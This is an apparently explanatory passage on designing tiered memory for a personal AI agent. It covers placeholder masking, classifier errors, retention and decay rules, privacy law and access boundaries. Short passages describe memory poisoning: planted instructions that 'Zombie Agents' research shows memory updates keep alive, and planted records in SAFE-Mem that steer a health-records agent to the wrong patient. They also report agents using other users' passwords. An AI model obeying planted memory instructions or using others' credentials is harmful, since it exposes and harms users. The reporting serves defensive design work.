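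1. A small model on her device finds the number, assigns it to PL3 and labels its type.
2. The device replaces the number with a typed placeholder, such as PASSPORT_NUMBER_1, and saves the link between the two in a local database.
3. The cloud service receives the message with the placeholder, and can store it, search for it and refer to it in a reply.
4. When a reply contains the placeholder, the device looks up the number and puts it back before Maya sees the text.

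Maya can choose which levels to replace. PL1 always passes through unchanged, so the cloud service can still learn that she prefers mornings.

The placeholder shows the model the type of information but not its value. To measure how much this helps, Chen and colleagues added several kinds of masking, each covering PL2 to PL4, to three memory systems: LangMem, Mem0 and Memobase. They asked 615 questions about users' conversation histories, including questions about private details, and had GPT-5.2 judge the answers.

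| Protection | LangMem: correct answers | Mem0: correct answers | Memobase: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
| Asterisks, never reversed | 38.7% | 26.8% | 21.6% |
| Placeholders without a type | 58.7% | 63.9% | 33.9% |
| Typed placeholders (MemPrivacy) | 64.1% | 67.9% | 37.9% |

Typed placeholders lowered scores by at most 1.3 percentage points on this benchmark and 1.6 on a second. Deleting sensitive text outright made the memory much less useful, which is a reason not to remove everything above a certain sensitivity level.

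Questions about a conversation are a favourable test, however, because the device can restore the right value in the answer. Some tasks require the cloud model to reason about the value itself. If a placeholder replaces Maya's diagnosis, the model cannot check whether a restaurant's tasting menu contains anything that might trigger a migraine. An agent filling in an airline's form in a cloud browser needs her device to supply the passport number at that moment, and the airline's page would then contain it.

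The type can itself be revealing. A placeholder labelled as a medical condition tells the cloud service that Maya has one. Chen and colleagues define the privacy risk of their system as

R = Pr(∃ s ∈ S : s ∈ A(X, Y, M))

where S is the set of private details in the user's message, X is the message after replacement, Y is the cloud model's reply, M is the stored memory, and A is whatever an attacker can recover from these three. The formula counts a failure if the attacker recovers even one detail. In their experiments, though, they did not run such an attack. They measured how well the model on the device found private details, which is a necessary condition for protecting them but does not show what an attacker could work out from the text around a placeholder.

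### How often classifiers get it wrong

Every sensitivity rule depends on a classifier, the software that decides which text is sensitive. Two measures describe its errors. Recall is the share of sensitive items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are sensitive.

Chen and colleagues tested classifiers on two sets of conversations. They wrote the first, MemPrivacy-Bench, with the help of models. It covers 200 invented users, with equal amounts of Chinese and English. They trained their own classifier on the conversations of 160 users and tested it on those of the other 40. The second set comes from an existing benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, and covers 20 users. Two LLMs labelled the private details in both test sets, and six people checked and corrected the labels.

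| Classifier | MemPrivacy-Bench: recall / precision | PersonaMem-v2: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| MemPrivacy, largest model | 87.2 / 86.9 | 95.1 / 94.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.2 / 78.7 | 86.8 / 86.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.1 / 65.4 | 89.5 / 87.7 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 34.3 / 40.0 | 85.8 / 85.8 |

About 81% of the messages in MemPrivacy-Bench contain private details, compared with 22% in PersonaMem-v2, which Chen and colleagues consider closer to real use. The higher scores on PersonaMem-v2 are encouraging, but it has only 22 examples of passwords and other PL4 secrets, so the scores are little evidence of performance on the most dangerous private details. OpenAI's filter scored low on MemPrivacy-Bench partly because it has only eight categories and did worse on Chinese text.

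Each detail's score is also an average of three marks, for finding the right text, assigning the right level and naming the right type, so the scores are not simple miss rates. If the classifier finds Maya's passport number and correctly names its type, but wrongly assigns it to PL2, it earns two thirds of a point. Yet if Maya had chosen to mask only PL3 and PL4, her device would still send the full number to the cloud. A classifier can also lose marks for naming an imprecise type even when the device hides the number perfectly.

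Errors in detecting private details can also damage the memory. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to find these details for Mem0, the share of correct answers on MemPrivacy-Bench fell from 67.9% to 32.2%. Speed on a phone is less certain than the paper suggests, because its largest model took about 0.4 seconds per message on PersonaMem-v2 while running on a data-center GPU.

Suppose Maya's agent considers saving 1,000 entries over a year, 50 of which are sensitive. The classifier flags 90% of the sensitive entries and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones, and the software doesn't save any flagged entry.

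| Entries | Refused | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sensitive | 45 | 5 |
| 950 ordinary | about 48 | about 902 |

The software wrongly keeps five sensitive entries and wrongly refuses about 48 ordinary ones. Ordinary entries are so much more common that they make up more than half of all refusals, even though the classifier rarely flags one. If its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 50 sensitive entries is about 0.5% (0.9^50). With 99% recall, the chance would still be only about 60%. A designer should therefore assume that some sensitive entries will reach the ordinary tier.

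When the software refuses to save a harmless preference, Maya notices because she has to repeat herself, and she can ask the agent to save it. She may never notice a diagnosis that was saved by mistake. This is a reason to accept more refusals of harmless entries in exchange for fewer sensitive entries saved by mistake, up to a point. If the software asked her about each flagged entry instead of refusing it, she would get about 93 questions a year, over half of them unnecessary, and might start approving entries without reading them.

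If one classifier decides both whether an entry is sensitive and whether to show a notice, any sensitive entry it misses will produce no notice. Anthropic mentions safeguards and evaluations for Claude's memory, but its help page gives no error rates, so users cannot tell how often this happens.

Some categories are easier to detect than others. International bank account numbers (IBANs) contain two check digits that software can verify, so a fixed rule can catch most of them. No such rule would identify "I can't travel until my permit comes through" as a statement about immigration status. A designer can therefore use fixed rules for numbers and a model for everything else.

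### What ordinary entries reveal together

A classifier that examines entries one at a time can classify each one correctly and still save entries that together reveal a diagnosis. Maya's calendar might show pharmacy stops on several weekdays and canceled morning calls on the same days. None of these entries mentions her health, but together they suggest a recurring illness, and a medicine named on a receipt could narrow it down to migraines.

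The problem is easier to handle when the software writes its conclusion down. If consolidation produces the derived memory "Maya probably has migraines", the classifier can examine that sentence before the software saves it. This check is necessary even if derived memories inherit the strictest label among their sources, because here every source has an ordinary label.

Privacy law also covers what an agent infers about a person. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of a consumer. In Maryland, health data includes any personal data that a company uses to identify someone's health status, so a pharmacy visit could become sensitive if a company uses it that way. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* reports the UK regulator's warning that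 agents may unexpectedly infer special category data, even when their purpose is unrelated to it. The operator then needs a valid basis under Article 9 of the UK GDPR for data it did not intend to collect.

Inferences can also be wrong. *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper about personalization in Gemini (Venkatachary, 2026), describes a user who buys heavy metal concert tickets for a brother, which leads the model to assume that the user likes heavy metal. If Maya were collecting her mother's prescriptions, the same mistake would lead the agent to record an illness Maya doesn't have, and that record would contain a clue about her mother's health.

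A conclusion that the software never stores is harder to deal with, because the model can draw it again whenever the pharmacy visits and the cancellations appear in the same context window. Google addresses this with a rule about the model's behavior. According to Venkatachary, the model aims not to make proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, although it will discuss them if the user asks. This may prevent an awkward remark, but it leaves the clues in memory and relies on the model to follow the rule.

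Saving less detail is more practical than refusing to save any clue, because an agent that manages a calendar has to know about appointments. For scheduling, the agent needs to know that Maya is busy from 8:30 to 9:00, but not that she is at a pharmacy. Deleting old calendar entries after a short time would also leave fewer clues to combine.

### Sorting Maya's six items

A workable rule for Maya's agent combines the legal categories with the harm that each item could do if it leaked:

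| Item | What the software does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for morning appointments | Saves it by default | It serves scheduling and could do little harm |
| Migraine diagnosis | Refuses it unless Maya opts in for a stated purpose, and otherwise saves only how to handle cancellations | Health is a special category, and scheduling does not require the diagnosis |
| Client's confidential rate | Saves it for invoicing, marked as confidential | Invoices require it, but the client could suffer if others saw it |
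| Passport number | Keeps it out of memory, and asks again or takes it from a protected store on Maya's device | Only travel bookings require it, and a thief could use it |
| "New bank details" for a supplier | Refuses the account number | It is a financial account number |
| Procedure for filing expenses | Saves the steps after replacing the client's name and the amount with typed placeholders | The steps are harmless, but the worked example is not |

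A designer cannot just copy a list from a privacy law, because such laws protect information about people, and the client's rate is a secret between two businesses. A classifier trained on personal data may also miss it, so Maya needs a way to mark things as confidential herself, or the software could look for words such as "confidential" in the message containing the rate.

The rule keeps the fraudster's account number out of memory, but it also keeps out the supplier's real one because it doesn't distinguish between them. To pay an invoice, the agent would have to get the account number from another source, such as the list of approved payees at Maya's bank. It should not use the latest email, because the fraudulent number came from there.

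## Setting how long each tier lasts

The software needs a rule for deleting each entry it saves. With a fixed expiry date, it deletes the entry a set time after saving it, such as 30 days. Under decay with disuse, each entry's score falls over time and rises when the agent uses the entry, and the software deletes entries whose scores fall too low. Under purpose-based deletion, the software deletes an entry when the task that justified saving it is over, so it would delete Maya's passport number when her return flight lands.

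| Rule | Who can predict when an entry will go | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Anyone who knows when the software saved it | Deletes something Maya still needs |
| Decay with disuse | Nobody in advance, because it depends on future use | Deletes what she rarely needs and keeps what the software often retrieves |
| End of purpose | Anyone, if a clear event such as a flight ends the purpose | Misjudges whether the purpose is over |

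Hu and colleagues distinguish forgetting by age from forgetting by frequency of use. If a memory's score depends only on its age, when the agent will forget it is as predictable as an expiry date. Counting uses makes this unpredictable, because nobody knows what Maya will ask her agent next month.

### How a decay score works

Several decay rules for agents come from ACT-R, the architecture that researchers use to model human behavior. It gives each stored entry a base-level score:

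B = ln(Σ t_j^(−d))

Here t_j is the time since the entry's j-th use, and d is a decay rate, usually near 0.5. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) explains that the score reflects both how often and how recently the agent used the entry. Each use adds to the sum, but its contribution shrinks over time.

Suppose the agent used an entry 1, 10 and 100 days ago. With d = 0.5, the three uses contribute 1, 0.316 and 0.1, so the entry scores ln(1.416), or about 0.35. An entry that it used once, 10 days ago, scores ln(0.316), or about −1.15.

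In ACT-R, a low score makes an entry hard to retrieve but does not remove it. A designer who wants to delete entries has to add a threshold, and how long entries last then depends heavily on the settings. *Memory Bear AI* (2025), which builds an agent's forgetting mechanism on this equation, gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the typical range for d. If the software deletes entries that score below −2, an entry used once lasts 17 days when d is 0.7, 55 days when it is 0.5, and more than two years when it is 0.3.

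Other systems use an exponential curve. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) gives an ordinary fact a starting weight of 1, and the fact leaves the working tier when its weight falls below 0.1. This takes 46 turns if the software never retrieves the fact, and 206 turns after the last retrieval if it has retrieved the fact ten times. Those 46 turns could take one busy afternoon or a quiet month, so the operator could not give Maya a date. *FadeMem* (2026) measures time in days and has two layers. The least important entries lose half their strength after about 11 days in one layer and about 5 in the other. More important entries last longer, so predicting how long an entry will last also requires knowing how the software rated it.

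Retrieving a fact in Edogun and colleagues' system resets its weight to 1, so reading the memory also changes it. The researchers had to prevent their 1,985 test questions from altering the store. In a system without that precaution, Maya could keep a suspicious entry in memory longer just by searching for it.

### Why frequent use is a poor measure of value

Suppose a user once mentioned a penicillin allergy, and the agent last used the note 180 days ago. With d = 0.5, the note scores about −2.6. The memory also holds a fraudster's account number, which the software has retrieved for an invoice every week for the past eight weeks, most recently seven days ago. It scores about 0.5. With a threshold of −2, the software deletes the allergy note and keeps the account number, whose score rises with every fraudulent payment.

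Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, found a similar problem in a model's cache, the internal record of a conversation kept so the model doesn't have to process it again. They wrote 100 conversations of 30 rounds each, in which a user mentioned two important facts in passing, such as an allergy or a medication. They then compressed the cache to 20% of its size and asked about those facts. The model recalled them 97% of the time with the full cache, but at most 1% of the time with any compression method they tested.

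One of those methods kept the text that had received the most attention from the model so far, which is similar to rewarding use. It ranked the important facts in the top half, but after reserving space for the beginning of the conversation and the latest messages, it had room for only about 7 of 161 blocks of text. Recall returned to 80% when the cache could keep 60% of its contents. These figures come from a cache, so they do not predict how often a decay rule would delete an allergy note from a database of saved entries. But in either kind of store, a fact mentioned in passing shows few signs of its importance until someone needs it. In 99% of the failures, the assistant asked the user for the missing information instead of inventing it, which reduces the danger if the user realises why it is asking.

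One remedy is to count only uses that helped. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) proposes a score based on "qualified" successful uses, with extra credit for reliable sources and a penalty for contradictions. Reddy (2026) tested a related approach in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, using an agent that performed simulated household tasks and could keep only 50 records of earlier attempts. In ordinary runs, deleting the oldest records worked about as well as more elaborate rules or unlimited memory.

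Reddy then added three records of failed attempts for every real one. Under oldest-first deletion, the share of retrieved records that were relevant fell from 15.8% to 3.8%. Under a rule based on success, redundancy and several other features, it fell only from 16.9% to 16.6%. The agent still completed 94 of 100 tasks under the first rule and 97 under the second, a difference too small to be conclusive. The simulation also had accurate information about whether each task had succeeded, but Maya's agent might record a payment to a fraudster as a success because the bank accepted it.

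Another remedy is to exempt some facts from decay, as Edogun and colleagues do for core facts about the user. This would protect the allergy note if the software classified it correctly. But a passport number is also a core fact about the user, so the software would keep it forever.

### What forgetting does to accuracy

*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent can forget before its answers get worse. The Microsoft team's system removes near-duplicates, then deletes low-scoring memories until the rest fit a target size. The team tested it on 500 LongMemEval questions, first with about 50 past sessions per question, then with 475.

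| Target size of the memory | Correct answers, about 50 sessions | Correct answers, 475 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 78.4% | 71.2% |
| 200,000 tokens | Not reported | 70.1% |
| 115,000 tokens | Not reported | 65.6% |
| 50,000 tokens | 76.2% | 49.2% |
| 25,000 tokens | 76.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 57.0% | Not reported |

A memory limit of 25,000 tokens made no clear difference with 50 sessions but lowered performance by 32 percentage points with 475. The longer test used slightly different retrieval settings, though these are unlikely to explain such a large gap. As the history grows, a memory of fixed size keeps a smaller share of it, so a designer who tests only on a new user's history may miss the problem.

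Forgetting did not improve overall accuracy in either test, but LongMemEval contains little repetition, so there was little useless material to remove. On a log of software issues, where repetition is common, the system shrank the store by 58%, and 97.2% of its retention decisions were correct by the researchers' measure, compared with 75.4% when it kept everything. That measure is based on which events later activity referred to, so it doesn't show whether an agent did its work better.

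Removing outdated facts can improve answers, provided that those facts are correctly labelled. For *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) wrote 530 questions about facts that may change, such as the home city of a user who moves from Boston to Austin. In one condition, the model received all the relevant facts. In the other, the software first removed facts labelled superseded or expired, unless the question was about the past. With perfect labels, removal raised accuracy by 17.5 to 23.4 percentage points across three models.

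Vinayaka then replaced some labels at random and repeated the test on 204 of the questions. With the most errors, removing facts lowered accuracy by about 18 points compared with supplying everything. A further test with Claude Haiku 4.5 separated the two kinds of mistake:

| Share of labels targeted | Gain when errors kept outdated facts | Gain when errors removed current facts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +18.0 points | +4.7 points |
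| 40% | +10.7 points | −3.3 points |

Removing a current fact did more damage than keeping an outdated one, because the model can sometimes work out which of two facts is newer but cannot use a fact it never receives. Keeping every fact and labelling it also did harm when many of the labels were wrong. GPT-4o-mini then scored 11.8 points lower than it did without labels.

Vinayaka recommends testing how often the software removes facts that matter, and keeping everything without labels if no such test is possible. That advice is sensible when accuracy is the only concern, but keeping Maya's passport number too long is worse than deleting it too early. If it is deleted, she has to type it again, whereas keeping it gives a thief more time to find it. The software should therefore delete doubtful entries in the sensitive tier, but ask before deleting an allergy, because a mistake there could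 injure someone.

### What the law requires

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The article sets no fixed period, and it allows longer storage for public-interest archiving, research and statistics, subject to safeguards. Under the regulation's introductory text, controllers should set time limits for erasure or periodic review. When they collect data from people, Article 13 requires them to tell those people the storage period or, if that is impossible, the criteria for deciding it. Article 5(2) also requires them to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

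A provider could partly justify using a decay formula as one of those criteria, because an entry that nobody has used for two years is probably unnecessary. But frequent retrieval does not show that an entry is still necessary. If the software retrieves Maya's passport number whenever she mentions travel, one mention a month keeps the number's score above −2 forever with d = 0.5, even if she never books another flight. The score does not show which purpose a retrieval served or whether that purpose required it.

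A low score may not lead to deletion either. Edogun and colleagues move faded facts to an archive, which the software still searches each time it receives a question. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that fading a record does not satisfy a deletion request if the right query can still retrieve it. Such a record also counts as stored data under the GDPR, so archiving it does not end the storage period.

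A provider that uses decay scores to decide when to delete memories should document, for each tier, its purpose, the reason for the chosen period and a latest deletion date. The score can move deletion earlier than that date but not later.

The amended US rule implementing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is more explicit. The Federal Trade Commission's changes took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them. Companies covered by the rule may keep personal information from a child under 13 only for as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which they collected it, and may not keep it indefinitely. They must also publish a written retention policy that states why they collect the information, the business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it. A homework assistant for young children could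 not meet this requirement with a decay score alone, because the score provides no timeframe.

### Periods in current products

Google, OpenAI (*Temporary chat in ChatGPT*) and Anthropic (*Use incognito chats*) keep different kinds of conversation for different periods. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers developers AgentCore Memory, which stores raw events, such as messages, and can extract longer-lasting memories from them. AWS's *Memory* lists the expiry period for events as a required setting.

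| Stored data | Period | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini activity | 18 months by default | The user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion |
| Gemini chats seen by human reviewers | Up to three years | Deleting the activity does not delete them |
| Gemini temporary chats | 72 hours | Feedback that the user submits can last up to three years |
| ChatGPT regular chats | Until the user or a workspace policy deletes them | Permanent deletion follows within 30 days, unless legal or security reasons prevent it |
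| ChatGPT saved memories | No expiry stated | The user can delete them, but logs may remain for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT temporary chats | Up to 30 days | The user can save one as a regular chat |
| Claude incognito chats | 30 days by default | An Enterprise customer can set a longer period |
| AgentCore raw events | 1 to 365 days | The developer must choose |

Temporary and incognito chats are still stored, but in short-lived tiers. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, partly in case its systems fail, and OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, account owners can export incognito chats, so an employee's chats may not be private from their employer.

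The products also differ in what a temporary chat can read. ChatGPT users can let a temporary chat use existing memories, though it won't create new ones. Claude's incognito chats don't use memory, but they can read the preferences in a user's profile. Either kind of chat would stop the agent from saving Maya's migraine to memory, but a ChatGPT temporary chat with personalization on could still bring up a diagnosis saved earlier.

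Even a fixed period has exceptions. OpenAI says it permanently deletes chats within 30 days of a user's request unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. In 2025, a US court order in a lawsuit by the New York Times required the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and that continuing duty ended on September 26. An honest description of a retention period therefore has to mention such exceptions.

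These products tend to define retention periods most clearly for raw conversations, while the memories extracted from those conversations may have no end date. AWS's *Create an AgentCore Memory*, for example, describes AgentCore's setting as the retention period for raw events. If Maya's agent used such a service with a 30-day limit, the email about "new bank details" would expire, but the false account number extracted from it could remain, with no evidence of where it came from. Google's Memory Bank, a similar service for developers, addressed part of this problem in 2025 with a setting for how long extracted memories last.

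A designer can avoid this by deleting an extracted memory no later than its source, or by keeping a short note of the source's sender and date. Kerestecioglu and colleagues propose something similar for old memories, reducing them in stages until only a record that they existed remains. Such a note is useful for oversight, but it needs a deletion date if it identifies someone.

### Moving an entry to a longer-lived tier

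Promotion means moving an entry, or a memory derived from it, from a short-lived tier to a longer-lived one. *NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) describes a system that promotes a short-term fact after three retrievals and deactivates any that goes unused for 24 hours. In this system, personal facts, preferences, instructions and skills skip the short-lived tier. The design by Kerestecioglu and colleagues reviews recent events every six hours and promotes the 20% that score highest on factors such as recency, surprise and whether a task succeeded.

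Neither trigger shows that an entry is true. Under a three-retrieval rule, the fraudster's account number would qualify as long-term knowledge once the agent had retrieved it for three invoices. Sultan and colleagues have not yet measured how their rules affect an agent's performance.

*DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, includes stricter instructions for a model that decides what to keep. Apart from records of events, an entry must meet four conditions:

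- The user stated or explicitly confirmed it.
- It describes the right person or thing.
- Remembering it would change later answers or actions.
- The agent could not easily get it from another source.

Under the instructions, a single repetition, purchase or success is also never enough to prove that something is stable. The account number fails the first condition because Maya never confirmed it. Her preference for mornings meets all four because she stated it herself and it affects every appointment.

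AWS's *AGENTPERF03-BP01 Implement tiered memory management systems* recommends automating both promotion and deletion, because memory would otherwise grow faster than people could review it. Automatic promotion is reasonable for entries like Maya's preference for mornings. The designer should require her approval to promote her diagnosis, a client's confidential rate or a new procedure, since these could expose someone or cause repeated mistakes. To avoid constant interruptions, the software could list these entries for her once a month and let any she ignores expire on their original dates.

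A waiting period adds some protection. In Kerestecioglu and colleagues' design, the agent cannot retrieve a newly promoted summary for about a week, which would give Maya time to reject it. But the original event stays available during that week, so the agent could still read the account number in the email. Their experiments did not test the waiting period, because the benchmark has no memories that the agent uses repeatedly over several weeks.

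The designer also has to decide whether promotion restarts an entry's time limit. If it does, an entry with a 30-day limit can last indefinitely, because the software can rewrite it as a new summary every four weeks. An attacker could exploit this too. Lin and colleagues discuss research on "Zombie Agents", in which later memory updates renew planted instructions and keep them active across sessions. When a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, by contrast, the user has chosen to keep it longer. Anthropic does not let users turn an incognito chat into a regular one. This makes the chat's status more predictable, but a user who changes her mind has to copy anything useful before closing it.

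A workable rule is that only Maya can reset a memory's deadline, by restating or confirming the fact. Retrieval, rewriting and automatic promotion leave the deadline unchanged, and a derived memory takes the earliest deadline among its sources. The drawback is that a summary of three months of calendar records would expire with the oldest record, even if newer ones still supported it. The software could then write a new summary from the remaining records, but it should not use the expiring summary as evidence, because that would carry over the old information.

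### Periods for Maya's six items

The periods below depend on fixed dates and on when a purpose ends, regardless of how often the agent uses an entry. The numbers are judgments, and another designer could reasonably choose different ones.

| Item | How long it lasts | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for morning appointments | 12 months after Maya last stated or confirmed it | The software asks whether it is still true |
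| Migraine diagnosis, if she opted in | Until the stated purpose ends, or six months after her last confirmation if that is sooner | The software asks before the deadline and deletes it if she does not confirm |
| Client's confidential rate | Until the client pays the final invoice, with a yearly check that the work is continuing | The software deletes it |
| Passport number, on her device only | Until the return flight lands | The device deletes it |
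| Record of the email offering "new bank details", without the account number | 90 days, however often the software retrieves it | The software deletes it |
| Procedure for filing expenses | No fixed end, with a review each year and whenever the tax rules change | Maya approves a new version or retires the procedure |

Maya's preference can last a year because an outdated one leads, at worst, to an inconvenient suggestion. The diagnosis has a shorter limit because a leak would do more harm and deleting it does little. When she cancels, the agent can still offer a new time without knowing the reason. An allergy that affects what the agent orders would need the opposite default. If she did not answer, the software should keep the note and ask again before the next order.

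The client's rate has a clear purpose but no predictable end date, so the yearly check covers a client who stops sending work. Tax law may require Maya to keep old invoices for years, but they can stay in her accounting system, where the agent does not read them for every task. The agent has to keep the passport number until the return flight because the airline may ask for it again at check-in.

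The record of the suspicious email lasts 90 days because a supplier who bills monthly would probably ask about a missing payment within two or three invoices, and Maya could then see when the message arrived and who appeared to send it. The expenses procedure has no expiry date because the agent would otherwise have to work it out again, repeating its early mistakes. Keeping it longer adds little privacy risk once placeholders have replaced the client's name and the invoice amount.

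## Setting who may read and write each tier

Permissions determine who can use an entry during its retention period. A principal can read an entry if the software may copy it into a session that serves them. Writing covers adding, changing and deleting entries. A designer should set read and write permissions separately, because a bookkeeper may need to read Maya's expenses procedure but have no reason to change it.

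| Boundary between | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Maya's bookkeeper reading her diagnosis | Lessons from one person's work that would help another |
| Purposes | The diagnosis appearing in an email to a client | Facts that serve several purposes, such as her preference for mornings |
| Agents | A calendar agent reading a client's rate | Continuity, because Maya has to tell each agent the same thing |

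### Boundaries between people

Maya's provider serves other customers, and its software may keep all their memories in one store. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) measured how often such a shared store exposed another user's password to an agent, and how often the agent then used it. The experiments used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users whose accounts an agent can log into and change.

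The agents did not always use what they retrieved. Misuse happened mainly when the only password stored for an app belonged to someone else and was worded as if it were the current user's. When the user's own password was also present, misuse nearly disappeared. Naming the owner in each entry is therefore a useful second layer behind access control. Ordinary tests can miss the problem, since 29 runs passed the benchmark's official check even though the agent had used another user's access token.

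According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account. Mem0 keeps all users' entries in the same physical storage and filters each search by user, agent, session and app identifiers. A filter can be as effective as a separate store, but only if the software applies it everywhere. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) tested the product AgentMemory, which failed to keep users' memories apart. A later issue report found that AgentMemory's shared search function left out the agent filter.

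Agents that share a memory can see entries meant for other agents. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes intended only for finance agents.

A designer can reduce this risk by sending every request through one central check, as *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) proposes. The check then still applies when a faulty agent omits its own filter. In 450 trials with shared memory, none of the 1,798 retrieved items came from the private conversation type, but the trials included no deliberate attacks. The check covers only reading, so an agent with permission to write can still store false information.

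Giving each user a completely separate memory can remove most of the benefit of sharing one. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) tested this with EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about patients' health records by writing code. One user of the shared memory planted records that directed the agent to the wrong patient. Separate stores prevented all the wrong code from running, but they also removed 71.4% of the memories the agent would have retrieved for harmless questions.

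SAFE-Mem prevented as many wrong actions and removed only 2.0% of those memories. It lets users share entries but blocks code from running if the patient identifier appears only in entries that another user controls. The agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the targeted user's questions, so preventing wrong actions depended on the check before the code ran. Without that check, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded.

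Some kinds of entry are better to share than others. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents that learned from other users' experience of websites sometimes also applied those users' preferences, despite labels showing whose they were and instructions not to use them. The paper suggests retrieving preferences only from the current user's own store. For example, a group of translators could share a procedure for filing expenses while each keeps her preferred hours in her own store.

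People also differ in what they consider private, so a fixed list of shareable topics would be wrong for some users. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests whether private facts in one user's files reach another user's memory. It bases its privacy labels on individual survey answers, so the same category can be private for one user and not for another.

Users can share an entry without giving other people control over it. Under the rules in *AIM* (2026), a shared memory still belongs to the user who created it, and a request to delete another user's memories has no effect. However, *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no method that combined strong usefulness, access control and reliable forgetting when several people shared an assistant.

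### Boundaries between purposes

Maya is the only user when her agent writes to a client, so a boundary between users would not keep her migraines out of the email. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained this problem with her theory of contextual integrity, under which privacy requires information to flow in ways that suit the social setting. Maya's diagnosis belongs in a message to her doctor, but a client who learns of it may stop giving her urgent work. The diagnosis is equally sensitive in both messages, so the agent cannot decide from a sensitivity label alone which one should include it.

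The undivided memories that Joshi and Bogen criticised in January 2026 have no such boundaries. They also warned that when an agent connects to outside apps or other agents, its memory can leak into shared pools. Project Liberty's *your data is ais memory*, which discusses their article, gives the example that an AI system might infer from a search for gluten-free restaurants that a person has celiac disease, and this might then affect the health insurance options they see. If each entry were labelled with the task it serves, such as scheduling or invoicing, the software could block its use for anything else.

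CIMemories, a benchmark that Mireshghallah and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether models respect these boundaries without such a rule. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it gives a model an invented user's memories and a series of tasks, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Labels specify which personal attributes are appropriate to share in each task, so medical history, for instance, would be labeled inappropriate for a loan application.

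Leaks accumulate as an agent completes more tasks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had inappropriately revealed about 26% of attributes at least once after 48 tasks. Training designed for this problem kept the figure below 5%. In the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, the benchmark's lead author argued that better models alone would not solve the problem, because scores on social reasoning had stayed flat while coding and mathematics improved. The training result suggests that targeting the problem directly can help, but *Privacy Collapse* found that later fine-tuning for helpfulness can undo such restraint, so that a model volunteers an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

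Telling the model who is asking may not help either. *MemArena* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, another small model, the relevant memories and varied the information it received about the requester. The model disclosed 94–98% of the answers it should have withheld, whether it was given nothing about the requester, only a name, or also how close the requester was to the memory's owner. Larger models may do better, but a designer can avoid relying on that by having software remove forbidden entries before the model receives anything.

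### Rules for each recipient

*EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that decides what an agent may tell each recipient. Maya would assign her contacts to numbered levels, where a higher number means less trust. Level 0 contains only Maya. Other levels can have separate "life" and "work" domains, so her sister and her oldest client could share a level but receive different information.

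A model then assigns each remembered event to a category that Maya has linked to a level. An event that fits no category goes to level 0, so only Maya can see it. The system can also make exceptions for single events. Sun and colleagues write the final permissions as

V* = B(W(V_base))

where V_base contains the pairs of people and facts that the levels allow, W adds exceptions that grant access, and B removes access. Because B comes last, a prohibition always overrides a grant. If Maya's work category lets regular clients see her rates, the confidentiality agreement can add a prohibition for everyone except the client concerned. The model finally rewrites the permitted material to remove or blur anything the recipient should not learn.

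Sun and colleagues tested the system on ten invented life stories, each covering 7 to 18 months, with 94 answers written for particular recipients. Guided only by a prompt, the model revealed at least one forbidden fact in 73.8% of answers. Limiting the model to conversations that involved the recipient reduced the rate to 47.7%, and EP-Mem reduced it to 18.0%. The tests supplied the relevant conversations directly because existing retrieval methods could not find them reliably, so the results do not show how the whole system would perform.

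They also ran a small test on two CIMemories profiles. Completeness measures how much of the information needed for a task appeared in the answer.

| Method | Memories supplied, on average | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four versions of a prompt | 144.5 | 99.3–100% | 24.1–47.0% |
| Filtering alone | 10.4 | 31.8% | 35.7% |
| EP-Mem's rules and filtering | 13.7 | 46.5% | 59.2% |

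Prompts almost completely failed to prevent leaks, and supplying fewer memories reduced them the most. EP-Mem gave more useful answers than filtering alone but also leaked more. These results are weak evidence because they come from only two profiles, and Hannoon and colleagues note that many labels are missing from the released version of CIMemories.

Liu has a simpler rule that needs no judgment about topics. An entry may enter the context window only if everyone who can see the current conversation is in the audience recorded with that entry. If the software counts an email's recipient as a viewer, the confidential rate, recorded with Maya and one client as its audience, could appear in an email to that client but not to another.

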